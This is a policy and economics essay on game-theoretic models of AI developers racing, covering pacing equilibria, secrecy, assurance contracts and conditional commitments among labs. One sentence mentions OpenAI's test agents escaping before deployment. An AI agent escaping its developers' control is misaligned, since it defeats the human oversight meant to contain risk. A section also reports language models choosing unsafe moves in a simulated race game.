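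The general cutoffs for the hazard are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, or 0.10 and 0.25 in this case. Only the racing profile is an equilibrium below the first cutoff, both profiles are equilibria between the two, and only the pacing profile is an equilibrium above the second. When the hazard varies with distance, Fudenberg and Koh instead use an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value.

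Each cutoff for the hazard equals the profit growth a developer gives up by slowing from full speed to *g*. If both developers slow down, each gives up 0.10 a year, because its own slower progress lowers its profit growth by 0.25 but its rival's slower progress raises it by 0.15. If the leader slows down alone, it gives up 0.25. When the hazard is above 0.25, a leader at the threshold prefers to slow down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

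Frameworks could help most between the two cutoffs, where the outcome depends on what developers expect of each other, as in the assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so," and Amodei said he would prefer that. Taken at face value, their answers put both companies above the first cutoff, but not necessarily above the second.

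A developer with a small lead may lose little profit by trying to slow down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows until its rival catches up, finds that the rival won't slow down, and goes back to racing. Its profits are worth 0.3396 times its initial rate of profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have made by racing throughout.

Faster safety progress also favors pacing. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.125. The racing profile would then no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.15.

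### What is profitable may still be dangerous

At a hazard of 0.08 a year, both developers do better by racing, even though racing forever makes disaster certain, after 12.5 years on average. They accept this because disaster costs them only their future profits, which they discount heavily. Developers who also cared about the harm to everyone else would show restraint at lower hazards.

Even developers that cooperate may not choose the safe pace. At 0.15, another of Fudenberg and Koh's results applies, and the developers can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing jointly. Each tolerates the other's turn because its own comes later. Taking turns is also an equilibrium, so an agreement that both companies like and keep could still expose everyone to avoidable risk.

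The model leaves out other dangers too. It assumes that a follower adds no risk as long as it stays behind the leader, however poor its safeguards, but a real follower could lose control of its AI system or let criminals misuse it. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises whatever the developers do, which rules out the possibility that either neglects safety research to save money.

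### Pacing compared with a leader clause

The pacing profile, like Anthropic's leader clause, lets the leader wait. But it also has developers that are level with each other advance together, no faster than safety does. Appendix A does not require level developers to delay if they lack strong safety arguments.

They also differ in which leaders should wait. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold, the hazard is 0.15, and the follower needs *T* years to catch up while the leader paces. Waiting is worth 2.86 + 2.14e^(−0.35*T*) times the leader's current annual profit, and racing is worth 4 times that profit. The leader therefore prefers to wait only if the follower can catch up within about 1.8 years, which means a lead of about 0.9 points, or 11 months of development at full speed. With a longer lead, it earns more by racing and never letting the follower catch up.

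Anthropic's clause applies only while its lead is long, so it may require restraint just when a profit-seeking leader would gain most by breaking its promise. The clause reduces this conflict by letting Anthropic resume before it loses its whole lead. Above a hazard of 0.25, there is no conflict, because the leader prefers to wait however far ahead it is.

Developers that are already above the threshold are harder to restrain. At a hazard of 0.15, two evenly matched developers would pause only if safety could catch up within about a year. If it needed longer, they would race, because waiting would mean giving up growth while their existing models remained dangerous. In this model, it is therefore very important that pacing starts before capabilities move far ahead of safety.

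### When developers can hide their models

The threat to race in response deters a developer only if its rival would notice in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Before deployment, rivals can't see the model, and it creates neither profit nor risk. A developer can race in secret for *L* years and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) points before its rival responds. The rival never closes that gap, even if it then races forever.

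At a hazard of 0.15, secret racing is worth 10 − 6e^(−0.1*L*). This is 4 with no lag, as before, but it exceeds the 5 from pacing once the lag is longer than about 1.8 years. The longest lag at which pacing can last is about 8 months at a hazard of 0.12 and 4.6 years at 0.20. Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one.

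These lengths suggest that secrecy is most damaging when pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing, but they depend on invented parameters and don't establish that a real developer could safely hide a model for 1.8 years. The calculation probably also understates the temptation to hide a model, because a real developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its research. Hidden models can also be dangerous before deployment, as when OpenAI's test agents escaped.

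Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is very high, because if only one of two equally advanced developers slows down, the other keeps pushing the frontier and the world is no safer. The test of equilibrium used here is weaker than the one used for the earlier results, since it checks only whether a developer would gain by changing its plan at the start.

### When stopping is permanent

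*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers that can't restart after they stop, perhaps because they have lost their teams and infrastructure. The risk comes from developing new technology and ends when both have stopped. Each developer keeps the profits from what it has built, but the one that stops first loses ground until its rival stops too.

If two developers can each see immediately when the other stops, they will eventually stop racing, as long as the risk at some point outweighs the gain from continuing. The leader's decision to stop gives its rival a reason to stop too. But competition can delay that decision for a long time. In one example, the developers stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 if they always split the market evenly. If market share depends on who has the better technology, they may continue until it reaches 0.8.

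Delays in seeing a rival stop make this worse. If developers learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is certain. If they learn of it quickly enough, both eventually stop, but each wants to stop second. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

Each developer may also suspect that its rival would never stop. In a simpler version with a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when this suspicion is strong. When it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Faster news can then do harm at first, because it lets a developer wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Once the news is fast enough, stopping first becomes attractive. A published framework might reduce the suspicion, but probably not by much if the company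 can rewrite it next month.

### How much one developer's restraint helps

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down without waiting for a formal agreement, so it matters how rivals respond to one developer's restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, studies a race in which companies divide their resources between speed and safety. It finds that companies may keep racing even when reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. But if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

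Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one company slowing down alone. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. If they race, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, as in Gan's earlier model. Under the common rule that maximizes their combined payoff, development takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. If only one company adopts the slower rate, its rivals slow down part of the way, and the industry gets part of the benefit.

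In this model, the companies race mainly to win a commercial prize. At racing speed, reaching the end a month sooner adds 0.083 to the cumulative hazard. If a company's only reasons to hurry were impatience and bearing just a third of the hazard, it would accept an increase of only 0.0075, so the prize must account for the rest. Removing the contest for the prize before addressing the other two factors would close over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if racing carried a 75% chance of catastrophe, or 69% of the gap if that chance were 25%.

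However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The calculation therefore shows what would have to be true for such a race to be rational, not how strongly real companies respond to the prize. But it helps explain why safety requirements alone may not slow companies down. Even if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing would still carry a 53.6% chance of catastrophe, because each would gain as much as before from arriving first.

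### When more information makes a race worse

An older model leads to a different conclusion about transparency. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. Each team values winning without a disaster at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's win without a disaster at 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster.

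Suppose there are two teams, enmity and µ are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005 because only half of victories are safe. But its own victory also becomes 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, and since it wins half the time, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.005, cancelling the gain.

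The chance of disaster is then 50%, and it rises to 67% if the teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. The formulas in the paper give these results when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

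Information does harm here because a team that knows it has a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Teams choose only once, so they can't use the information to respond when another team breaks a promise. Openness helps in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model because teams can respond this way. Revealing capabilities may therefore be risky if developers have no plan for responding to what they learn. A framework that specifies the response could make the same information useful.

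The table also shows how much safety depends on what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the model to pledges to share profits, and finds that early pledges can guarantee full safety and leave every company better off. If the winner in the two-team case gave a third of the prize to the loser, the loser would get half as much as the winner. This is equivalent to an enmity of 0.5, so with no information both teams would choose full safety, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5. A team that already knew it was likely to win would have less reason to sign a pledge.

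### Punishing broken promises

Frameworks might also last if developers lost enough by breaking them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. The winner of each race gets a large prize, and developers that tie split it. An unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may lose everything in a disaster.

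If the risk of disaster is below about 33%, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones because they reach the prize sooner. Between about 33% and 78%, two safe developers would do better, but unsafe behavior still spreads. Up to about 67%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. From there to 78%, it is closer to an assurance game, but trusting the other developer is too risky. Above about 78%, safe behavior spreads by itself.

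Han and colleagues then let developers promise, before they race, to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. They can keep the promise, break it or refuse to make it, and some that keep it also punish those that break it. Developers that refuse aren't punished, but they don't win easily either, because most of those willing to promise race unsafely against them.

Developers that keep their promises and punish cheats become the most common type in the lower part of the dilemma range. At higher risks, developers that are always safe take over. Punishment works best when it harms the punisher little, and cheats can survive when it harms the punisher too much. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheats instead, though a weaker penalty works less well in the dilemma range.

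The main penalty in these simulations cuts the speed of a developer that breaks its promise from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a safe developer, but a single fine under California's SB 53 would hardly slow a developer. The simulations also cover only pairs of developers, and they assume that developers can detect broken promises and that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. They support promises with real penalties more than they support current frameworks.

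### How people and language models race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a similar race. They analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of the participants they recruited online. In each round, two players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. A safe move earned 1 point if the other player also moved safely and 0.6 if not. An unsafe move earned 2.4 points if the other player moved safely and 2 if not.

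The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the players split the points if they were tied. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

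The results supported neither of the study's two preregistered predictions. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. One possible reason is that the rules rewarded taking a small risk. In a nine-round race against someone who was always safe, a single unsafe move would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even in the most dangerous treatment. That would earn about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe and splitting the prize.

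The rival's last move mattered more. When two players were level, a player who had just played safe had about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next if the rival had just played unsafe rather than safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this effect was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. These findings came from analyses that weren't planned in advance, and they don't establish that the rival's move caused the response. Still, they fit the earlier experiments on conditional cooperation and suggest that one developer's unsafe move could spread even without a loosening clause.

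In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared these results with races between language models. Each of seven models played 60 times against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time.

| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
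| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

Players with similar averages could behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, but its choices depended little on its rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost all the time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. This is close to the best strategy for two players acting together. Two players who were always unsafe would average 61 points at the lowest risk, slightly more than the 59 for two safe players, but only 7 at the highest. This kind of coordination may be much easier for a model playing its own copy than for rival companies.

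The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions. Across the models tested this way, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used a model to help plan its strategy could therefore get advice to hold back or to race, depending largely on how it described itself.

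It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The seven models in the comparison, which didn't include this one, may have understood more, though most of them were also small and cheap.

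Neither experiment let players make promises, inspect each other's plans or punish a breach, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. They are therefore better evidence about how a race reinforces itself than about whether companies would keep to their frameworks. Testing whether they would requires an experiment in which players can first adopt clauses like those developers have published, then choose whether to keep them.

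## Promises that take effect only when enough others sign

In the simulations by Han and colleagues, a promise to act safely took effect only if both developers made it. Economists call this an assurance contract, a promise that binds its signers only once enough others have signed. Crowdfunding sites work the same way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. An assurance contract among AI developers would address Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause, because signing would not commit a developer to stopping alone.

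An assurance contract works in four steps:

1. Organizers publish a duty, such as stopping at a capability threshold until a developer has a strong safety argument.
2. They set the number of signers required, *k*, out of the *n* developers that could sign.
3. They set a deadline.
4. If at least *k* developers sign in time, the duty begins for all the signers. If fewer sign, nobody owes anything.

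### When everyone has to sign

In the prisoner's dilemma near the start, two developers got 4 each if both restrained and 2 each if both raced, while a lone racer got 5 and its rival got 0. Suppose the two developers, A and B, can sign a contract that commits them to restraint but takes effect only if both sign (*k* = *n* = 2), and that both race if it fails.

| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
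| **A signs** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **A refuses** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If B signs, A gets 4 by signing and 2 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 either way. So signing never leaves A worse off, and it leaves A better off if B signs. This assumes that signers keep their word. A developer that signed and then raced alone would still get 5, so the contract also needs a penalty for breaking it.

The contract turns a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game, which is easier to solve. *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) called the many-player versions of these games the isolation paradox and the assurance problem. *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) argues that a utilitarian should want to turn any isolation paradox into an assurance problem.

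Conditional promises make the problem easier but don't solve it, because "nobody signs" remains an equilibrium. If B won't sign, A can't bring the contract into force, so A gains nothing by signing. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. The mayor announces that work will start only if every resident agrees to help. A resident who expects even one neighbor not to sign up has no reason to walk to the town hall.

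For a developer, signing might involve legal fees, months of negotiation and awkward questions from investors. Suppose this lowers its payoff by 0.1. A then gets 1.9 if it signs and B refuses, and 3.9 if both sign. Signing is the better choice if A thinks there is more than a 5% chance that B will sign.

That is far less than the 2/3 that A needed in the assurance game without a contract. If five developers all have to sign, A needs about 47% confidence in each rival, compared with just over 90% without a contract, because the chance that all four rivals sign is then 0.47⁴, or about 5%.

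Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more optimistic result for goods such as a streetlight. People pledge as much as they like and get their money back if the pledges don't cover the cost. Every equilibrium outcome is then efficient, so people fund the streetlight whenever it is worth more to them in total than it costs. The result assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, and it relies on a strict definition of equilibrium that excludes any strategy that is sometimes worse than another and never better.

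Refusing to sign is such a strategy as long as signing doesn't reduce a developer's payoff. If signing reduces it by 0.1, each developer does better by refusing when the other refuses, so nobody signing is still an equilibrium even under the strict definition.

### Paying signers if the contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is a dominant assurance contract, in which whoever offers the contract pays the signers if it fails. Suppose a fund promises 0.5 to each signer of a failed contract. A gets 2 by refusing, whatever B does. If A signs, it gets 3.9 if B also signs and 2.4 if B refuses (2, minus the cost of 0.1, plus 0.5). Signing is now better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore sign, the contract succeeds, and the fund pays nothing.

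The payment only has to exceed the cost of signing. If signing costs each of five developers $5 million, the fund could offer each signer $10 million. It would owe at most $40 million, to four signers, because the contract would succeed if all five signed. A government or a large foundation could afford that.

But the payment helps only with developers that would welcome joint restraint and doubt that others will sign. A developer that prefers an open race would still refuse, or would sign only to collect the $10 million when it expected someone else to refuse. Tabarrok considers a case where people's valuations of the good are private and spread evenly between zero and a maximum. The most profitable contract for a large group then succeeds only half the time. A LessWrong post, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, also casts doubt on whether such contracts can raise much money,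 because it is hard to identify many people who value a good above some minimum.

Conditional agreements are probably easier to reach among a few developers that talk publicly about pausing than among a large group of strangers. But each developer might still exaggerate its reluctance to sign in order to get better terms.

Experiments suggest that failure payments work. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten students two minutes to pledge a total of 300 experimental dollars to a project. The project was worth a random amount between 20 and 100 to each student, and every group stood to gain much more than it would pay.

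| If the project failed | Share of projects that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Students got their pledges back | 43.5% |
| They also got a 20% bonus on all their pledges | 60.5% |
| They also got a 20% bonus, but only on pledges from the first minute | 67.0% |

The difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost less. It also addressed a weakness of the other bonus, which encouraged students to wait until the last few seconds, when they sometimes failed to coordinate. Without a bonus, early pledges were a good sign of whether a project would succeed. Successful projects had attracted 209 dollars by the halfway point, and failed ones only 129. Students were less likely to pledge in the second half if the others had pledged little in the first.

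The participants were students spending small sums, and a developer can't sign a little at a time. Still, the results are a reason to line up several signers before announcing a contract and to pay only those that sign early.

### When the contract can start without everyone

Organizers might set *k* below *n* so that one refusal doesn't stop the contract from taking effect. But then developers are again tempted to stay out. Suppose there are five developers. As before, they get 4 each if all restrain and 2 each if all race. If one races while four restrain, the racer gets 5 and the others get 3 each. Signing is free, and there is no failure payment.

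| Other developers that sign | *k* = 5: A signs | *k* = 5: A refuses | *k* = 4: A signs | *k* = 4: A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Three | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Two or fewer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If all five have to sign, A has no reason to refuse. If four are enough and the other four have signed, A gets 5 by staying out and only 4 by joining. The contract can still succeed with exactly four signers, but every developer would rather be the one that stays out.

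Suppose they can't agree on who stays out, and each signs with the same probability, which is 80% in equilibrium. There is then a 41% chance that exactly three others sign, in which case A gains 1 by signing, and a 41% chance that all four do, in which case A loses 1 by signing, so the expected gain and loss cancel. The chance that at least four developers sign is about 74%, so the contract fails about a quarter of the time even though they would all be better off if it succeeded. A failure payment of 0.5 raises the chance of success to about 79% and removes the equilibrium in which nobody signs.

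Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a recent experiment on holdouts in which the payment had a larger effect. Participants owned assets that were worth more together, and a sale went through only if enough of them agreed to sell. Those who held out could earn more than those who sold. By the second half of the sessions, enough owners agreed nearly twice as often with a failure payment as without one.

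Organizers can't safely set *k* too low either. If the lone racer took such a large lead that the other four got 0 instead of 3, a contract with *k* = 4 could leave its signers worse off than an open race, and developers would have a good reason not to sign. The threshold has to be high enough that signers do better than the 2 they would get in an open race, even if everyone else races.

The temptation to stay out also depends on the game. In the assurance game, a lone racer got 3, less than the 4 from joining, so a threshold below *n* would do no harm.

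### The National Popular Vote compact

US states have used an assurance contract to try to change how the country elects its president. Members of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact promise to give their electoral votes to the candidate with the most votes nationwide, but only once members hold a majority of electoral votes, which is 270. According to National Popular Vote (2026), which campaigns for the compact, 18 states and the District of Columbia have joined, with 222 votes in total.

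The Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote* takes effect only when enough states have enacted it "in substantially the same form", so a state cannot count toward the threshold with a weaker promise. Safety frameworks have no such rule, which is one reason developers with very different duties can all say they have a framework.

The National Popular Vote compact has stricter rules on leaving than any safety framework. Under the version published by the Massachusetts Legislature, the compact governs an election only if its members hold a majority of electoral votes on July 20 of that year. If a state withdraws in the last six months of a president's term, the withdrawal takes effect only after the next president or vice president has qualified. Since terms end on January 20, a state that dislikes the way the election is going after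 July 20 can't leave in time to affect it.

The compact also shows how slowly an assurance contract can gain signatories without a deadline. Maryland joined first, in 2007, and the members are still 48 votes short. States lose little by waiting, but AI developers could pass several capability thresholds in much less time.

### A clause for safety frameworks

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Such a document could include an assurance contract. The table gives one possible wording, with illustrative numbers, next to the matching clause Anthropic already has.

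| Part | Possible assurance clause | Anthropic's matching clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "If our model reaches the shared capability threshold, we will not train it further, use it internally or release it until outside assessors accept our strong safety argument." | Anthropic delays as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as the relevant competitors do |
| Signers | "Any developer on the public register may sign, with or without a safety framework." | None; Anthropic judges which competitors are relevant |
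| Trigger | "The duty begins on the same day for all signers, once developers with 85% of the computing power on the register have signed this text." | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument |
| Deadline | "If the signers have not reached 85% by June 30, 2027, our signature lapses." | None |
| Penalty | "We will deposit $10 billion. If the assessors find that we broke this promise, the signers that kept it will share our deposit." | None |
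| Exit | "We may leave after six months' notice, or after 60 days' notice if the signers fall below 85%." | The duty ends when Anthropic has matched its competitors or no longer has the evidence |

The most important difference is that Anthropic's clause takes effect only if competitors already have strong safety arguments, while the assurance clause only requires them to sign. A signature is also much easier to verify than a safety argument, and one secretive competitor can't release everyone else from their promises unless it has more than 15% of the computing power.

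The deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, a signer gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back, so it has to lose more than 1 if caught. But if signer A expects signer B to cheat, A gets 0 by keeping its promise and 2 by cheating too, so the penalty would have to exceed 2 to keep A honest.

A smaller deposit is enough if forfeited deposits go to the rival. Suppose the deposit is worth 1.1. If B cheats, A gets B's 1.1 by keeping its promise, but only 0.9 by cheating (2 minus its own deposit). If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by keeping its own and 3.9 by cheating. A deposit of just over 1 therefore makes keeping the promise the better choice whatever B does, provided the assessors catch every breach.

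Leaving should be slow enough that a developer can't quit as soon as the promise becomes inconvenient. But the duty can't run forever, because computing power keeps growing during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries to stop advancing their AI systems. The longer the pause lasts, the faster either country could break away, which leaves the other less time to respond. In the paper's main example, keeping the agreement is in both countries' interest for 18.9 months. That figure depends on assumed payoffs and monitoring costs, but a contract of this kind would need regular reviews.

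An assurance clause could do harm if a developer used it as an excuse to do nothing until others signed. The wording above lets a signer keep its existing promises in the meantime, and the contract should probably require it to. Otherwise, Anthropic could replace a leader clause that binds it today with a promise that might never take effect.

### Who has to sign

Counting published frameworks would be a poor way to set the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists frameworks from Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere alongside those of the developers closest to the frontier. If a contract required signatures from eight of the twelve companies that had frameworks in March 2025, it could take effect without Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. It would also leave out DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which had no frameworks to put the clause in, so the wording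 above lets a developer sign without a framework.

Chinese developers are the hardest case. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks from AI very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei objects to a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. An assurance contract partly answers this objection, because American signers would not be bound until Chinese developers had signed too. Lifland would go further and pause AI research before negotiating, to gain time and show China that the offer was serious.

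Gan's model gives a rough estimate that an American contract could last about a year without Chinese signers. In the model, the follower starts six months behind, but 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. A year is just enough for the 12 months of safety work in the worked example, but far too short if Lifland is right.

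Organizers could therefore start with American developers and give Chinese developers a later deadline, perhaps nine months into the pause. If the Chinese developers hadn't signed by then, the American developers could end the pause before losing their lead. A Chinese developer might refuse, hoping to catch up, but it would know that refusing would restart the race.

Developers that publish their models' weights need to sign before they reach the threshold, because they can't withdraw a model after releasing it. An open-weight developer with a small share of the world's computing power could still do a lot of damage with one release. Organizers might have to require the signatures of a few such developers by name.

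New companies pose a different problem. Unlike the number of electoral votes, *n* can grow after the contract takes effect, because a wealthy company could buy enough chips to join the frontier within a year or two. The register would need frequent updates, perhaps adding any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in California's law. If a newcomer pushed the signers' share below 85%, the signers would have the 60-day notice period to persuade it to sign before any of them could leave.

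### When one developer refuses

If everyone has to sign, one developer can block the contract, and the risk of this grows with the number of developers. If each of five is 90% likely to sign, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is about 59%. With twelve, it is 28%. A developer that knows its signature is essential can also demand concessions, such as a higher capability threshold or an exemption for a model it is already training. In the five-developer example, the other four would gain 2 points each from its signature, so they might agree to large concessions.

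Requiring only ten of the twelve developers to sign would raise the chance of success from 28% to 89%. But this rule gives a small laboratory the same weight as the largest developer, so the two that refuse could be the ones with the most chips. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, instead of 12.

Weighting signatures by computing power, as the electoral compact weights states by electoral votes, deals with this. Suppose the five developers have these shares:

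| Developer | Share of computing power | Signers' share if it alone refuses | Does the contract reach 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 65% | No |
| B | 25% | 75% | No |
| C | 20% | 80% | No |
| D | 15% | 85% | Yes |
| E | 5% | 95% | Yes |

Neither D nor E can now block the contract alone, but they can if both refuse. If the contract had instead required any four of the five developers to sign, A could have stayed out and raced with 35% of the computing power. Even with weighting, developers could hide chips or rent them after the count, and A, B and C can each still block the contract.

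The electoral compact has the same weakness. In November 2026, Democrats won control of both legislative chambers and the governor's office in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Nevada and Arizona. Together these states have 61 electoral votes, more than the 48 the compact still needs. But if either Pennsylvania, with 19 votes, or Michigan, with 15, refused to join, the other four would fall short.

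Organizers could also set several thresholds, with a heavier duty at each. Once signers together held half the computing power, they might share safety research and open their safety arguments to outside assessors. At 70%, they might also wait 30 days before using a new model for AI research, and at 85% the full duty to stop would begin. One refusal would then delay the strictest duty without preventing the others. Working in stages has some theoretical support. Bagnoli and Lipman found that when people choose among several levels of a public good, a single round of pledges doesn't guarantee an efficient result, but a series of rounds can.

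Stages can also make holding out more attractive. If a partial slowdown by the others gives an outsider a payoff of 4.5, because it gains ground while the world becomes somewhat safer, it won't sign the full contract for a payoff of 4. The early duties should therefore slow signers down very little. Shared safety research suits the first stage well, especially if only signers receive it.

Reserving some benefits for signers also reduces the temptation to stay out later. Tabarrok points out that everyone accepts a dominant assurance contract, whatever the value of *k*, if only those who accept can enjoy the good. Developers can't reserve a lower risk of catastrophe for signers, but they could reserve access to one another's safeguards, and governments could reserve government contracts. In the example with *k* = 4, an outsider gained 1 by staying out, so benefits worth more than 1 would bring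 it in. Competition law may limit what rivals can agree to withhold from an outsider.

The largest developer, A, still has a veto. Without A's signature, the contract can't reach any threshold above 65%, and a threshold of 65% would allow developers with more than a third of the computing power to stay in the race.

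## Promises that refer to rivals' promises

An assurance contract needs organizers, a register and a shared text. Because developers publish their frameworks, one developer could try to achieve a similar result alone by including a clause that depends on the text of its rivals' frameworks as well as on what those rivals do.

Game theorists study such promises by imagining that players hand their decisions to computer programs that can read one another's code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a set of these programs a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing only its own.

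### A clause that looks for its own copy

Suppose developers A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once, and both submit this program: "Restrain if the rival's text is identical to this one. Otherwise, race." The texts match, so both programs restrain and each developer gets 4. If A submits any other program, B's program races and A gets at most 2. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, which it never is in the ordinary one-time game.

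This equilibrium is easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one program, which changes nothing about how it runs, would make the other program defect. Likewise, a stray comma in one framework would drop both developers from 4 to 2, although they had promised the same thing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between "incompatible cliques". A program could accept any text on a list, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance, and every text on it would have to accept the others.

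Developers could avoid the comma problem by adopting a standard clause by name and version number, and comparing only the name and number. But they would need to agree on the clause, which is much of the work of an assurance contract.

### What conditional promises make possible

In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published the commitment folk theorem. They showed that if two players can make their promises depend on each other's, they can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against a hostile rival. Either player can decline to make a promise.

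In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can always secure at least 2 by racing. The theorem therefore covers mutual restraint, which gives each developer 4, but also mutual racing and some very unequal bargains. For example, B might always restrain while A flips a coin to decide whether to race. A would get 4.5 on average and B would get 2, which is as much as B could guarantee by racing. Conditional promises make mutual restraint possible, but developers still have to settle on it over the other outcomes.

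*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier paper by the same four researchers, gives the example of price matching. If every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, a seller that cuts its price wins no customers from the others, so they all do best by charging what a monopolist would. A similar promise could slow a race, because a developer would gain less by speeding up if its rivals had promised to speed up in response. Competition authorities might be wary of such promises because they resemble price matching.

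### "I will if you will"

A clause that still works after a trivial change in wording has to depend on what the rival will do. Suppose A promises to restrain itself if B will, and B promises the same if A will. To find out what its own promise requires, A has to predict what B will do, and B has to predict what A will do. As with matching clauses, both promises are kept if A and B both show restraint, and also if they both race.

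A program that simulated its rival to settle the question would never finish, because the simulated rival would simulate the program in turn. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) assigns programs that never finish a default outcome, such as defection. Anthropic's matching clause has a similar default, because it imposes no duty unless Anthropic has strong evidence about its rivals.

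### Restraint by proof

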